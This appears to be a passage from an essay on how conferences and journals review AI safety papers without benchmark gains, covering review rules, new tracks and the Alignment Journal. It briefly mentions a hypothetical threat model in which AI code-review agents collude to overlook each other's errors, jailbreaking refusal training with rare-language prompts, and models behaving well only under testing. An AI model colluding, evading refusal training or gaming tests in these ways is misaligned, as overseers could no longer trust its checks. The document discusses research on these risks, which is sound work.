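Smaller benchmarks make the problem worse, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a benchmark has 400 harmful requests and the baseline fulfils 10% of them. The standard error of that figure is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. A team tries twenty variants of its training, none truly better than the baseline, and reports the best result. If chance affects each variant independently, the best of the twenty will score about 7.2% on average. The team appears to have cut harmful answers by more than a quarter, but the whole gain would disappear on a fresh set of requests.

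Lockwood calls the deliberate or careless version of this "SotA-hacking". The gain can come from a lucky random starting point or a small change in the code, as well as from the kind of tuning that misled researchers in language modelling. Dehghani, Zhao and colleagues add in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) that a method can look superior for reasons that have little to do with its quality, including the choice of benchmark tasks. Reviewers can reduce these problems by asking for repeated runs, equally careful tuning of the baseline and a fresh test set. These requests make a measurement more trustworthy, and a paper can satisfy them whether its score goes up or down.

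Even the strongest argument for requiring a benchmark improvement applies only to papers that propose a better method. A team that gets past a model's refusal training with prompts in a rare language may use a public benchmark, a proper baseline and a repeatable experiment, but its result is still a worse score. A conceptual paper may have no score, so reviewers have to judge whether its definitions are precise and its argument holds.

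## The view that conferences can be fixed by changing their rules and tracks

Reformers agree with critics that conferences undervalue some kinds of research, and with defenders that peer review is worth keeping. They want organisers to give reviewers standards that suit a refutation or a conceptual paper, or to create a separate track for such papers. NeurIPS tried both in 2026, when it asked authors to label main-track papers by type of contribution, ran a position paper track for the second year and added a track for reproducibility studies.

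### The instructions reviewers receive

None of the three conferences tells reviewers to require a record score. ICLR says in its guide for 2026 reviewers that falling short of the best published score "does not by itself constitute grounds for rejection". A paper can be accepted for any new and relevant knowledge that it demonstrates convincingly, including theory.

ICML doesn't mention the state of the art in its 2026 reviewer instructions. It asks reviewers whether a paper could open new directions or prove useful "even if the improvements are modest or domain-specific", which still assumes an improvement. ICML and NeurIPS both tell reviewers that "originality does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method" and that new insights from evaluating existing methods are equally valuable.

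ICLR already has a rule against SOTA-chasing, which reviewers may or may not follow, so reformers can't solve the problem just by writing one.

Other parts of the instructions suit method papers better than conceptual ones. ICLR's two example reviews both judge new reinforcement learning algorithms. In the favourable one, the reviewer asks for performance graphs on more tasks and a comparison of running time with two established algorithms. In the unfavourable one, the reviewer notes, among many other faults, that an older algorithm did better at the video game Pong. These comments are reasonable for an algorithm, but they won't help a first-time reviewer assess a paper whose main contribution is a definition.

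ICML's rating scale has a similar bias. A 5 out of 6 ("accept") requires "good-to-excellent evaluation", and the scale's example of a weakness that would lower a paper to a 4 is "limited evaluation". A reviewer could count testing a definition against difficult cases as evaluation, but many will probably look for experiments.

### Five types of contribution

For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS required authors to choose one of five contribution types for each main-track paper: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, or Negative Results. It introduced the types to encourage a wider range of papers, and expected most submissions to be General (NeurIPS, 2026). Reviewers fill in the same form for every paper but interpret its criteria differently for each type. For example, they shouldn't mark down a Theory paper for leaving out experiments, and they can count a rigorous new mathematical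 definition as a significant result.

NeurIPS expects a Negative Results paper to explain a disappointing result, not just report it, using proofs or careful experiments guided by ideas about the cause. The result must also change how people approach an important question and "run counter to a popularly held understanding". A proof that a straight line can't separate two groups with a curved boundary between them would be correct and important, but it wouldn't qualify because it would surprise nobody.

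However, authors can leave a fix to future work. This directly answers Bowers, whose reviewers complained that he had exposed failures without fixing them.

Concept & Feasibility is for very novel ideas that have large potential benefits and are too broad to validate in a single paper. Authors still need strong support for their claims, from any combination of experiments, analysis and conceptual argument. NeurIPS contrasts these papers with workshop papers, whose ideas may be only partly supported.

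NeurIPS warns that the bar for significance and originality is "high" for both types, but gives no such warning for the other three. It doesn't explain why, but it may be trying to avoid a flood of submissions, since failed experiments are common and bold ideas are easy to write down.

The example papers that NeurIPS lists give some idea of the standard. Its two examples of negative results are a proof that a risk score can't satisfy several definitions of fairness at once, and a 2016 study that overturned the usual explanation of why neural networks work on data they haven't seen. Both are famous, though organisers naturally pick examples that readers will recognise. The Concept & Feasibility examples are a new kind of neural network and a way to fit statistical models to large datasets. Each paper presents a method and tests of it, so neither example shows how reviewers should treat a paper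 that contributes a definition or a warning.

### A failed replication

Two hypothetical safety papers show where these criteria would cause problems. In the first, a team repeats the refusal training from the earlier example, whose developers reported that it cut harmful answers from 10% to 4%. On 400 new requests, the team finds that the training cuts harmful answers only from 10% to 9%.

On its own, this result wouldn't meet the quality criterion, and for good reason. The reported gain has shrunk from six percentage points to one, a difference of five. If the inventors also used 400 requests and chance affects each of the four percentages independently, the standard error of that difference is

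√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.91) / 400],

or about 2.7 points. The two results are less than two standard errors apart, so the disagreement could be bad luck.

Suppose the team investigates further and can now explain the failure in the paper: the training taught the chatbot to react to certain words that were common in the original requests but rare in the new ones. To count as significant, the method must also matter to other people. This is easy to show if several companies are about to adopt it, but difficult if almost no one has used it.

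The originality requirement may be the biggest obstacle. Many safety researchers might already suspect that refusal training is shallow, and a reviewer who shares that suspicion could call a paper that confirms it unsurprising. But a company that relies on refusal training needs evidence that it fails, even if experts had guessed as much. The requirement also gets harder to meet as the literature grows, because each published failure makes the next one less surprising but no less useful.

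### A new threat model

The second paper proposes a threat model, which is a description of what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, and what access or abilities that would take. It argues that AI agents that check each other's code could learn to overlook each other's mistakes without being told to cooperate. The paper defines when this counts as collusion, explains what kind of training might encourage it, and produces a simple case with two agents in a simulated company.

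Concept & Feasibility seems the natural choice, since no single paper could test the idea in every kind of company. But a reviewer might say that two simulated agents show little about thousands in a real business, and that the paper belongs in a workshop. The authors could wait for stronger evidence, but a threat model is most useful before the threat appears.

The reviewer might also question whether the idea is "highly novel", because economists have studied collusion for a long time. A Concept & Feasibility paper can qualify by changing how people understand machine learning, but much of the guidance is about new ways to solve problems, and this paper identifies a problem without offering a solution.

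Both teams might do better under General, which has no special bar. Under its guidelines, reviewers give credit for showing important properties of existing methods, which would suit the replication, and for new ways of framing a problem, which would suit the threat model. However, reviewers also consider whether a paper handles a difficult task better than earlier work did, and the guidelines don't state that a negative result needs no fix. The teams therefore have to choose between a high bar with criteria written for their kind of paper and an ordinary bar with general criteria. Neither authors nor reviewers can change the type after submission, so a team that chooses badly may have to wait for the next conference.

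NeurIPS does not appear to have published submission or acceptance figures by type for 2026, so outsiders can't tell how many authors used the new types or how those papers fared. Even acceptance rates would be hard to interpret, since a low rate for negative results could mean strict reviewers or weak papers.

Even if the types on the submission form worked perfectly, their effect would be limited. In the earlier example of a student choosing between two projects, the conceptual project would still take three times as long.

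### Papers about evaluation

NeurIPS's separate Evaluations & Datasets track has the clearest statement that authors don't need a better score. For papers that design or analyse benchmarks, NeurIPS tells reviewers that "Beating a baseline is not required". The track also has a category for papers that replicate, audit or stress-test earlier evaluations. NeurIPS values rigorously supported negative results in this track, even if they aren't surprising.

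The replication team could submit its paper to this track as an audit of the benchmark. The paper's main finding would then be that the original requests contained telltale words, so a chatbot could score well without becoming much safer. The track gives researchers who want to challenge a safety benchmark a good route into NeurIPS.

Conceptual papers fit this track less easily unless they lead to a measurement. NeurIPS says it would include *Fairness Through Awareness*, a largely theoretical paper from 2011, because its main contribution is the definition of a new fairness metric. The threat model could qualify if its definition of collusion became a test. That might be a useful next step, but it would also confirm the critics' complaint that ideas have to become measurements before conferences will accept them.

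### Position papers

Authors who want to make an argument can submit a position paper, which takes a stand on what people in the field should do. ICML had a track for these papers in 2024, and NeurIPS added one in 2025. ICML asks reviewers to rate how well the authors support their position, how important it is, and how much useful discussion it could start. Reviewers are asked not to comment on whether they agree. ICML published Lotfi and colleagues' critique of benchmark-driven AI as a position paper, so critics of the system have already been able to use the track to publish within it.

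NeurIPS accepts papers that support their claims with reasoning, experiments or a synthesis of other research, and publishes them in its proceedings. It expects authors to base claims about machine learning systems on technical research, and warns that urgency or importance doesn't excuse a weak argument. This warning is relevant to safety researchers who write about catastrophic risks.

The track was very selective in its first year at NeurIPS. It received 657 submissions, of which 140 were desk-rejected (NeurIPS, 2025). After withdrawals, 496 remained, and the chairs accepted 40, or about 8%, NeurIPS (2025) later reported. At the main track's acceptance rate of 24.5%, they would have accepted about 122.

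The chairs said they kept the number of accepted papers low to give each one more attention and help its authors reach a wide audience. They turned down some excellent papers because they were too technical or needed specialised knowledge that might limit discussion. These criteria could easily exclude a careful argument about how to define deceptive behaviour in a model. Authors complained that the track was too exclusive, and the chairs agreed that future years should aim for a higher acceptance rate.

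The pilot also ran late. About 35% of reviewers were unresponsive, according to NeurIPS (2026), and finding replacements delayed decisions so much that some authors missed the deadline for resubmitting elsewhere. Authors also couldn't discuss the reviews with reviewers, because the organisers had replaced the usual exchange with a survey.

For 2026, NeurIPS restored the discussion, put the track on the main schedule and planned to bring its acceptance rate closer to those of other tracks. It also decided to recruit reviewers from a pool shared with those tracks, partly because many people had seen a bias against technical topics.

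The track's 2026 rules allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes to the text. When the chairs ran the 969 submissions through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, 273 (28%) received the maximum score, compared with 8% of the previous year's sample.

Pangram splits a paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-written text. A paper gets the maximum score if every passage is flagged, even if AI didn't write every word. NeurIPS (2026) therefore repeated the analysis with passages of about 100 words, and also considered what authors had declared about their use of AI. The chairs decided to desk-reject 178 papers. For another 123, they asked for evidence that the authors had followed the rules, such as earlier drafts.

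Pangram's makers and outside auditors had reported that it wrongly flags fewer than one text in a thousand. The chairs tested which uses of AI it detects on only ten sample passages, so their check is weaker evidence.

Pangram's scores suggest that a track for arguments is especially exposed to mass-produced text, though they don't measure the quality of these papers' arguments. In a sample from the Evaluations & Datasets track that year, only 2% of papers received the maximum score. The chairs thought something about position papers contributed to the difference, but didn't say what. One possible reason is that an author can ask a chatbot for an argument and submit it without running any experiments. If reviewers have to read many such papers, they'll have less time for the conceptual work the track was meant to help.

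Some conceptual papers also don't fit the track. Authors have to explain in up to 250 words why their paper belongs there, and NeurIPS may reject it if it clearly meets another track's criteria. The threat-model paper would need to argue for a position, perhaps that companies should stop relying on agents to check each other's work. If most of it is still about the definition and the simulation, a reviewer might say it should have gone to the main track, and by then it's too late to switch.

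### A proposed track for refutations

In their 2025 *Position* paper, Schaeffer and colleagues propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track for papers that show what is wrong with earlier research, because conferences sometimes accept, and even honour, papers with serious errors. In 2022, for example, ICML gave an award to a paper claiming that a way of condensing training data protects people's privacy. Another team replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline, and that one of the proofs relied on an assumption stronger than its conclusion.

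A journal can retract such a paper or attach a correction, but machine learning conferences generally have no editors with that power. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that better reviewing would prevent the errors, because reviewers have only a few weeks and deep flaws can take much longer to find. With a refutations track, critics could examine a published paper for as long as they needed and submit their critique to a later conference.

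Under the proposal, refutations would not go to the main track, because reviewers there may not care about the paper being refuted or may have ties to its authors. Refutations also need different rules. The original authors should have a chance to respond, and anonymity may be impossible if the evidence includes a public exchange with them. The conference should also link the refutation to the original paper so that readers of either can find the other.

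Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that the apparent advantage of a new training method came from a badly tuned baseline. The researcher posted this on Twitter but never wrote it up, believing the field wouldn't value such a paper. In safety, failing to write up a similar finding could leave companies relying on a defence that a few specialists know doesn't work.

They chose the name "Refutations and Critiques" because a result can be reproducible and still mislead. Several papers had predicted that AI models would quickly deteriorate as they learned from text and images made by earlier models. The predictions followed from the papers' assumption that each new model would learn only from the output of the last one. Repeating the original experiments would have confirmed the results, but when other researchers mixed in real data, they found little or no deterioration.

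Another of their examples shows that refutations depend on conceptual work. In 2020 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini complained that the inventors of the InstaHide method had called it private without defining privacy. Nobody could prove them wrong, because they hadn't said what would count as a failure. Nobody can refute a paper that calls a chatbot "safe" or "aligned" without defining the term, either.

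Under the proposal, reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous and constructive, concerns a central part of the original paper, and matters to the field. Asking for constructive critiques might bring back the demand for a solution, which frustrated Bowers. Schaeffer and colleagues say only that critics could offer corrections, other interpretations or better practices, but a reviewer might require one of these.

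Schaeffer and colleagues also consider three objections. One is that the main tracks already accept important refutations. NeurIPS gave an award in 2021 to a paper that questioned years of reported progress in reinforcement learning, and ICML published one in 2018 that criticised defences against manipulated inputs for giving "a false sense of security". Schaeffer and colleagues reply that such papers have a harder time in review, and that the field had already wasted years before the 2021 paper appeared. They acknowledge that their evidence is mostly anecdotes and personal experience, and they have no figures on how many good refutations reviewers reject.

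A second worry is that the track might attract petty or hostile attacks, perhaps even organised campaigns against well-known researchers. The proposed standards are meant to keep these out. A refutation may also be wrong itself. One team attacked a method for making image classifiers robust, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues would require strict review, with several rounds of discussion if necessary, and would probably invite the original authors to take part. This would add work for reviewers, who say there are already too few of them.

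NeurIPS hasn't adopted the proposal. Its *2026 Conference* page lists calls for main-track, evaluation, position and reproducibility papers, but none for refutations. ICML's 2026 reviewer instructions include forms only for main-track and position papers, and ICLR's guide describes a single process for all submissions.

### The reproducibility track

The closest thing to a refutations track is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which became an official part of NeurIPS in 2026. It began at ICLR in 2018 as an experiment in which volunteers tried to reproduce published results. In NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), the organisers acknowledge that the field doesn't easily reward reproductions, because they don't introduce new designs or beat the best published score. The organisers value a careful failure to reproduce a result as much as a confirmation.

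NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* covers claims published in leading machine learning conferences and journals since 2025. Authors can also test whether a claim holds in new settings, which would allow some critiques of results that are correct but misleading. The track doesn't require surprising results, so the hypothetical replication would suit it well if the original paper was recent enough.

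Authors first need an acceptance from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that takes submissions all year. The MLRC committee then checks that the paper fits the track. Authors who wanted to present in 2026 still had a deadline, because they needed the journal's decision by 30 September.

MLRC (2026) accepted 16 papers for its first year as an official NeurIPS track. Their authors will present them on 10 December and can do so only in Sydney, not at the conference's other sites in Atlanta and Paris. The papers don't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings, so a student gets a journal article and a talk or poster at NeurIPS, but not a NeurIPS paper. That may matter to an employer who counts NeurIPS papers.

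## The view that conceptual safety work should be published outside the conferences

Some alignment researchers don't expect new conference tracks to help them much. They work on definitions, proofs and arguments about very capable AI systems, and would rather publish where reviewers know that kind of research. The Alignment Journal is the main attempt to build such a venue. Its two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, set it up with philanthropic money.

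### What the founders think is missing

The founders think machine learning conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities and too little on long-term conceptual understanding. They doubt that work without a benchmark gain has a good chance of acceptance, and they call the conferences' reviewing pool "restricted, rushed, and weakly motivated". They also say that traditional journals are slow and have editors who often don't know the alignment literature, while workshops filter poorly and give authors no formal publication. On forums, they say, a few popular pieces get close scrutiny and most others get little.

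The founders give no acceptance figures for conceptual papers and rely instead on what researchers commonly report. They also concede that even people in machine learning don't yet understand how the emphasis on record scores affects research. *Proceedings of ILIAD*, a 2025 account of the conference series that led to the journal, is less critical of mainstream research. It agrees that safety research at conferences leans heavily toward testable questions, but describes this as partly justified because today's models can guide theory and allow very useful experiments. Alignment theory's small share of conference papers may therefore partly reflect what researchers now find worth doing.

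The founders considered starting a conference instead, but a yearly deadline would have made authors wait, which is a bigger problem when a subject has only one suitable venue. Running an event would also have taken time away from reviewing. The founders wanted reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, whereas conferences recruit many of theirs from submitting authors. They accept that deadlines make people work faster, and hope to get the same effect by paying reviewers and giving authors periodic awards to aim for.

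### Paid reviews and public summaries

Under the founders' first proposal, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 for each page of the paper, not counting appendices. An editor could double that sum for an excellent review. Reviewers would also get $100 for each week by which they beat a four-week deadline, and one of them would get $300 for writing a public abstract. For a 20-page paper, the payments work out as follows:

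| | Standard review within three weeks | Excellent review within two weeks, plus the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $100 + (20 × $20) = $500 | $500 |
| Extra for quality | $0 | $500 |
| Extra for speed | $100 | $200 |
| Abstract | $0 | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

The founders think it is reasonable to pay reviewers an average of about $3,000 per paper, because they estimate that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. A large conference would struggle to pay this much. NeurIPS had 21,575 submissions in 2025 and would have spent about $65 million at that rate.

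Payment would give an editor with a fixed budget a reason to prefer short papers, although the founders think this can be appropriate because long papers take longer to review. Many government researchers and foreign students on education visas can't accept the money. They could have it sent to a charity, but that is a weaker incentive.

The public abstract, which the journal now calls a review summary, helps readers judge conceptual work, such as a new definition, that has no table of benchmark scores to show roughly what it achieved. In the summary, one reviewer explains what the paper does, where it is weak and who should read it. Authors don't have to endorse the summary, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't persuade the reviewers or editors to change something they object to.

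A summary from an earlier trial shows how this can give readers information that an acceptance decision alone would not. Abram Demski's paper was about when an agent that follows a particular theory of rational choice would want to rewrite itself. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, suggested that Demski's definition of a fair decision problem might matter more than the theorems. He also warned that the theorems relied on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic".

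### The trial at ODYSSEY

That trial took place at ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference in the ILIAD series on alignment research. The organisers had already published nine papers from their 2024 conference. They had asked each author to review two papers picked at random, so people often judged work outside their expertise, and the papers took more than eight months to appear. But *Proceedings of ILIAD* reports that enough authors submitted papers, which had been the organisers' main doubt, and that the quality was good.

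For ODYSSEY, the organisers aimed to finish reviewing within two months. They offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 for the abstract. With an average of 2.5 reviews per paper and $300 per review, the total was about $850 a paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers took longer to answer authors after the conference. The organisers had feared that authors and reviewers would quarrel over the abstracts, but they rarely did.

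This is weak evidence that payment makes reviewers faster, because ODYSSEY also had a fixed date. The founders admit that they couldn't separate the effect of the money from that of the deadline. When they described the trial, they hadn't yet paid the reviewers or surveyed them about the payments. Reviewers replied more slowly after the conference, which may mean that the date explained much of their earlier speed, and a journal that takes papers all year has no such date.

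### Papers that don't depend on a benchmark

The journal's editors ask for claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The earlier paper on refusal training would fail this test because nothing would be left to report without its benchmark score. A definition of what it means for a model to behave well only during testing would pass, and so would a proof that a certain kind of training can't prevent such behaviour. Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim.

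The editors say they would like more negative results, such as impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a reason the authors can explain. A failed formalisation would be hard to publish at NeurIPS, which requires a negative result to contradict a popular belief.

The editors also decline many papers without review:

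- benchmark and dataset papers
- evaluations of what models can do or tend to do, unless they come with a theoretical or conceptual advance
- attacks and defences that don't engage with theory
- unprincipled training techniques that authors judge mainly by performance
- interpretability papers that describe what is inside a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish.

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers in Silva's count, and the editor would probably reject many of those papers without sending them to reviewers.

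In that sense the journal mirrors the bias it was meant to counter, and its written rules are stricter than the conferences', since it excludes benchmark papers outright. But the effect on authors is different, because a good safety benchmark can go to the Evaluations & Datasets track at NeurIPS, while a theory of agents has fewer outlets. The ILIAD organisers had chosen their scope on the same principle, generally avoiding subjects that good journals already covered, including almost all interpretability. The journal's exclusions would do more harm if employers came to see publication in it as the mark of serious alignment research.

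Practical negative results are harder to place. In the earlier example, a team found that refusal training had taught a chatbot to react to telltale words. The paper is in scope if it is treated as a refutation of a published result, but the journal might reject it for lack of theory if it is treated as a result about a defence. The team could develop a general account of when training on a fixed list of requests teaches a model to respond to wording instead of meaning. That might make a better paper, but it would delay the warning to companies that use the method. When a reader asked about replications, a member of the journal's team said they didn't plan to accept them yet because they wanted to start with a tight, theoretical scope.

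The journal also has its own reasons to favour work that is easy to check. When another reader asked whether it would publish very speculative philosophy, the reply was that even a slight impression of softness could hurt a new journal in a technical field. An author with an important but vague idea might therefore add a theorem that proves little, much as Lockwood says authors add mathematics to please conference reviewers. The editors have tried to leave room for other work by accepting arguments without formulas if they are "precise enough to be wrong" and by listing moral philosophy among the journal's subjects.

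### The first submissions

The founders planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026 and did so on the 22nd, according to MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*. That day, the journal's home page listed four papers under review and no published ones.

Three of the four papers are mainly theoretical. The first works out when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions even if no single reviewer is fully aligned, and includes experiments with existing models. The second models how an AI that pursues an imperfect stand-in for human values could cause a catastrophe. The third extends a proof that sufficiently capable, general agents must contain a model of the world they act in. The fourth reviews the limitations of 23 proposed ways of controlling superintelligent AI, from shutdown buttons to debates between AI systems.

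All four suit the journal's aims, and most would be hard to rank by a benchmark score. Conferences might still have accepted them, since NeurIPS and ICML publish a good deal of theory. It is too early to judge the journal's speed. The founders hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, but expect to be slower at first.

### Other journals, forums and laboratory sites

A researcher who wants to avoid conference deadlines can already submit to TMLR, the journal that reviews papers for the reproducibility track. Its reviewers consider whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. A paper can meet both conditions without a better benchmark score, and a negative result or a definition could too. The Alignment Journal's editors set a higher bar for importance. They want each paper to be the most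 valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now, and they send a paper elsewhere if it is merely correct and possibly useful.

TMLR authors can also get some of the attention that comes with a conference. NeurIPS (2026) lists 88 papers in its 2026 journal track, whose authors will present them in Sydney, Atlanta or Paris. TMLR published 64 of them, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* 16 and the *Annals of Statistics* 8. The TMLR papers include one on detecting training data that an attacker has tampered with and another on how researchers identify the circuits inside a model. The journal track is still small compared with the main track.

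Reinforcement learning researchers have gone further and dropped the single annual submission deadline for their own conference. The conference's papers have always appeared in a journal, and on 29 October 2026 that journal, the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), began taking submissions all year. Authors whose papers are accepted by a set date, probably around May 2027, will present them at the next conference. The editors said that when they had to assign every paper at once, they often chose reviewers for availability rather than expertise. They also couldn't give a paper extra time if a reviewer failed to report or the discussion needed to continue. The journal's criteria for judging papers stay largely the same, so a field can drop the single deadline without setting up a separate venue for theory.

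Philosophers will soon have another option in OSPAIC, a conference on the philosophy of AI and computing with an annual volume from Oxford University Press. Seth Lazar, one of its editors, is also a senior editor of the Alignment Journal. OSPAIC could suit arguments that are too philosophical for a technical journal, but it also has a yearly deadline, the first on 14 February 2027.

Forums and AI companies' websites are faster than any journal. The main outlets compare roughly like this:

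| Outlet | Speed | Scrutiny | Career credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Journal | Authors submit at any time; the founders' long-term target is about a month | Paid reviewers, usually two or three, and a public summary | Uncertain, because the journal is new |
| TMLR | Authors submit at any time | Reviewers who check claims against evidence | A journal article, sometimes with a NeurIPS presentation |
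| Forum posts | Immediate | Anyone who chooses to comment | Mostly within the alignment community |
| Laboratory sites | As soon as the company agrees | Colleagues, then any outsiders who take an interest | Mostly within industry |

A good forum discussion can be better than peer review because interested readers may spot problems that two appointed reviewers would miss. But most posts don't get a good discussion, and the forums' own critics argue that status can decide which do. A company's researchers have models and data that outsiders lack, so their reports may contain evidence available nowhere else. However, the company decides which findings to release, and outsiders may be unable to repeat the experiments.

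Authors can get both speed and review by posting a paper on a forum, getting comments within days, and then sending it to a journal. The Alignment Journal requires authors to make a version public before they submit. Authors can't publish the same work in both the journal and a conference, but they can turn a conference paper into a journal article if they expand it substantially.

### arXiv's rule on position papers

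It has also become harder to publish an argument on arXiv, the free site where most machine learning researchers post their papers. Its moderators screen papers but don't send them for peer review. *Attention Authors* (2025), which arXiv published that October, explains that the computer science section will consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. Chatbots had made such papers quick and easy to write, and arXiv was receiving too many. According to 404 Media, arXiv described the change less as a new policy than as stricter enforcement of old rules. The Decoder reports that ordinary research papers are unaffected, but that other sections could adopt the same approach if they have similar problems.

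A conceptual paper isn't necessarily a position paper. One that offers a definition and proves something about it should count as ordinary research. The hypothetical threat-model paper is harder to classify. If it also includes an argument for changing what companies do, an arXiv moderator could reasonably call it a position paper, and its authors would then need a journal or conference to accept it before they could post it on arXiv.

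Researchers would still have other places to post conceptual safety work. The Alignment Journal recognises four other repositories, including PhilPapers for philosophy, and makes exceptions for kinds of papers that the repository that best suits them doesn't allow. Stanford's library has reminded the university's authors that they can post such papers on the Stanford Digital Repository and get a permanent identifier straight away. Independent researchers have no university library, and are more likely to post their work on a forum.

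### Prestige, reviewers and isolation

A new journal has little prestige, and a student who needs a job may not be able to wait for it to gain some. The conceptual project in the earlier example had a 15% chance of acceptance at each conference. Suppose it has a 50% chance at the journal, which is also an invented figure. If the author plans to submit only once, the journal is the better choice as long as an employer values its article at more than 30% (0.15/0.5) of a conference paper. If the author is willing to try three conferences, the chance of acceptance rises to 38.6%, and the article would have to be worth at least 77% of a conference paper.

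The founders hope that well-known advisers and awards will help. The advisers include Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI systems from human feedback, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. Awards would let the journal accept a fairly wide range of sound papers and still single out the best. But the founders recognise that editors would then hand out much of the prestige through a process that is harder for authors to scrutinise or appeal.

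Finding reviewers may be just as difficult. On the day it opened to everyone, the Alignment Journal had filled three of the nine reviewer places for its four listed papers. NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025) reports that the conference had 20,518 reviewers that year. That is only about one for each submission, so the conference's advantage is more the range of people it can call on than spare capacity. In a specialty as small as alignment theory, the few people who can check a proof may be the author's friends, collaborators or rivals.

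The journal's rules make this harder to manage. Anyone can volunteer to review a listed paper, which should attract people interested in the subject but may also attract the author's allies. Editors are supposed to assess volunteers' expertise before choosing them. Reviewers will also know who wrote each paper, because the public version must include the authors' names. The founders think hiding authors' identities is hopeless now that preprints are common and AI can help guess who wrote a paper. They may be right, but they are giving up a safeguard against reviewers favoring famous authors, which the conferences still try to provide.

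Theorists also risk talking mainly to each other. Engineers who train and release models are more likely to come across a paper at NeurIPS than in a small specialist journal. If conceptual researchers stop submitting to conferences, reviewers there will also get less practice at judging their work. The founders want to prevent this isolation by recruiting reviewers from other disciplines, and their senior editors include a neuroscientist and a professor of electrical engineering. But one reader thought their first announcement was written for people on LessWrong, and pointed to phrases such as "credibly status-accruing". A team member replied that this was how they tended to talk, and promised more conventional language.

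The founders warn that the journal, if run badly, could add to the noise in alignment research, waste researchers' time or become a bottleneck where people chase status. They also warn that coordinating poorly with similar projects could set the field back. They have promised to publish figures on turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction, and to continue only if the community's feedback is positive and the editors still think the journal achieves something that wouldn't happen otherwise. Most of that feedback will probably come from people who already value conceptual work, so the founders will also need to find out whether anyone else reads the papers.

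## Do reviewers mark down safety papers that show no benchmark gain?

Nobody has measured whether reviewers give safety papers lower scores for lacking a benchmark gain. Reviewers of such papers do ask for more comparisons, explanations and remedies, and luck has a large effect on which papers are accepted. But the evidence doesn't establish a consistent penalty, and most of it comes from studies that couldn't have detected one.

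The question is hard to answer partly because reviewers can have different reasons for asking for more work. For the team that gets past a chatbot's refusal training with requests in a rare language, one reviewer might ask for a test on a second kind of refusal training, which would make the finding more convincing. Another might want a training method that closes the gap, the demand that frustrated Bowers. Only a reviewer who marks the paper down because no score improved is SOTA-chasing. A count of complaints about "missing experiments" would lump all of these together.

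### Reasons for rejecting 24 safety papers

*What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) offers the closest look at reviews of safety papers, though its purpose was to test whether AI reviewing systems notice the problems that decide whether a paper is accepted. To get a record of human reviewers' objections, Jin collected 48 papers on AI safety and alignment from ICLR 2026, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2025. The conferences had accepted 24 of them and rejected 24.

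Language models split the human reviews into 670 separate concerns, then used the area chair's written explanation to label what became of each one after the authors replied. An area chair might consider a concern resolved, accept it as a limitation, dismiss it or never mention it. In 79 cases, about 3.3 for each rejected paper, the area chair treated the concern as a reason to reject. A check of the records for all 48 papers found no concerns that the models had invented.

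Jin doesn't report how many of the 79 involved a missing baseline or a disappointing score, so we can't tell from the study how often either one gets a safety paper rejected. Individual cases do show that comparisons matter. One rejected paper proposed a new defence for language models. The area chair objected that the method mostly extended existing ones, that the authors had compared it with only a few other defences and left out recent ones, and that they had tested it on only two models. The area chair also counted it against the paper that its reviewers hadn't joined the discussion, which the authors had little control over.

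These requests were mostly fair for a new defence, because readers need to know whether it works better than existing ones. The area chair also complained that the comparison was incomplete, not that the defence had performed worse. A team proposing a definition or a threat model would have more reason to think reviewers had applied the wrong standard, but Jin doesn't describe a rejection of that kind.

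The same study lists typical reasons for rejection, including a failure to test against defences that adapt to an attack. The list is only a rough guide to what human reviewers think, because another entry closely matches a criticism that Jin elsewhere attributes to one of the AI systems.

Area chairs also accepted papers that reviewers had criticised quite heavily. Reviewers of one paper on attacks against AI agents thought it mainly repackaged known ideas, and the area chair agreed that this was a limitation but still accepted it. Reviewers of a safety benchmark paper doubted the reliability of the AI judge that had scored the results, but the conference made the paper a spotlight, a distinction given to a small share of accepted papers.

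The AI systems were stricter. Most treated between 25% and 55% of their concerns about accepted papers as reasons to reject. For one accepted paper, human reviewers had noted that the authors hadn't formally validated their main measure, and the area chair considered it resolved. An AI system called the same problem fatal. If reviewers relied on such tools to decide which problems matter most, an ordinary gap in the experiments could count against a paper more than it does now.

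Jin selected the 48 papers from about 2,950, keeping only those with at least three substantial reviews, at least two specific technical criticisms and a clear explanation from the area chair, so they are far from a random sample. These criteria make sense for testing AI reviewers, but they exclude the cases that would interest critics most. A conceptual paper would probably have been excluded if a reviewer wrote only that it "lacks experiments" and the area chair agreed in a single line.

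The selection also makes it hard to compare accepted papers with rejected ones. ICLR supplied 18 of the 24 rejected papers but only eight of the accepted ones, so differences between the conferences may partly explain any difference between the two groups. And 19 of the 48 papers deal with benchmarks, and a benchmark paper can contribute a new test without improving anyone's score.

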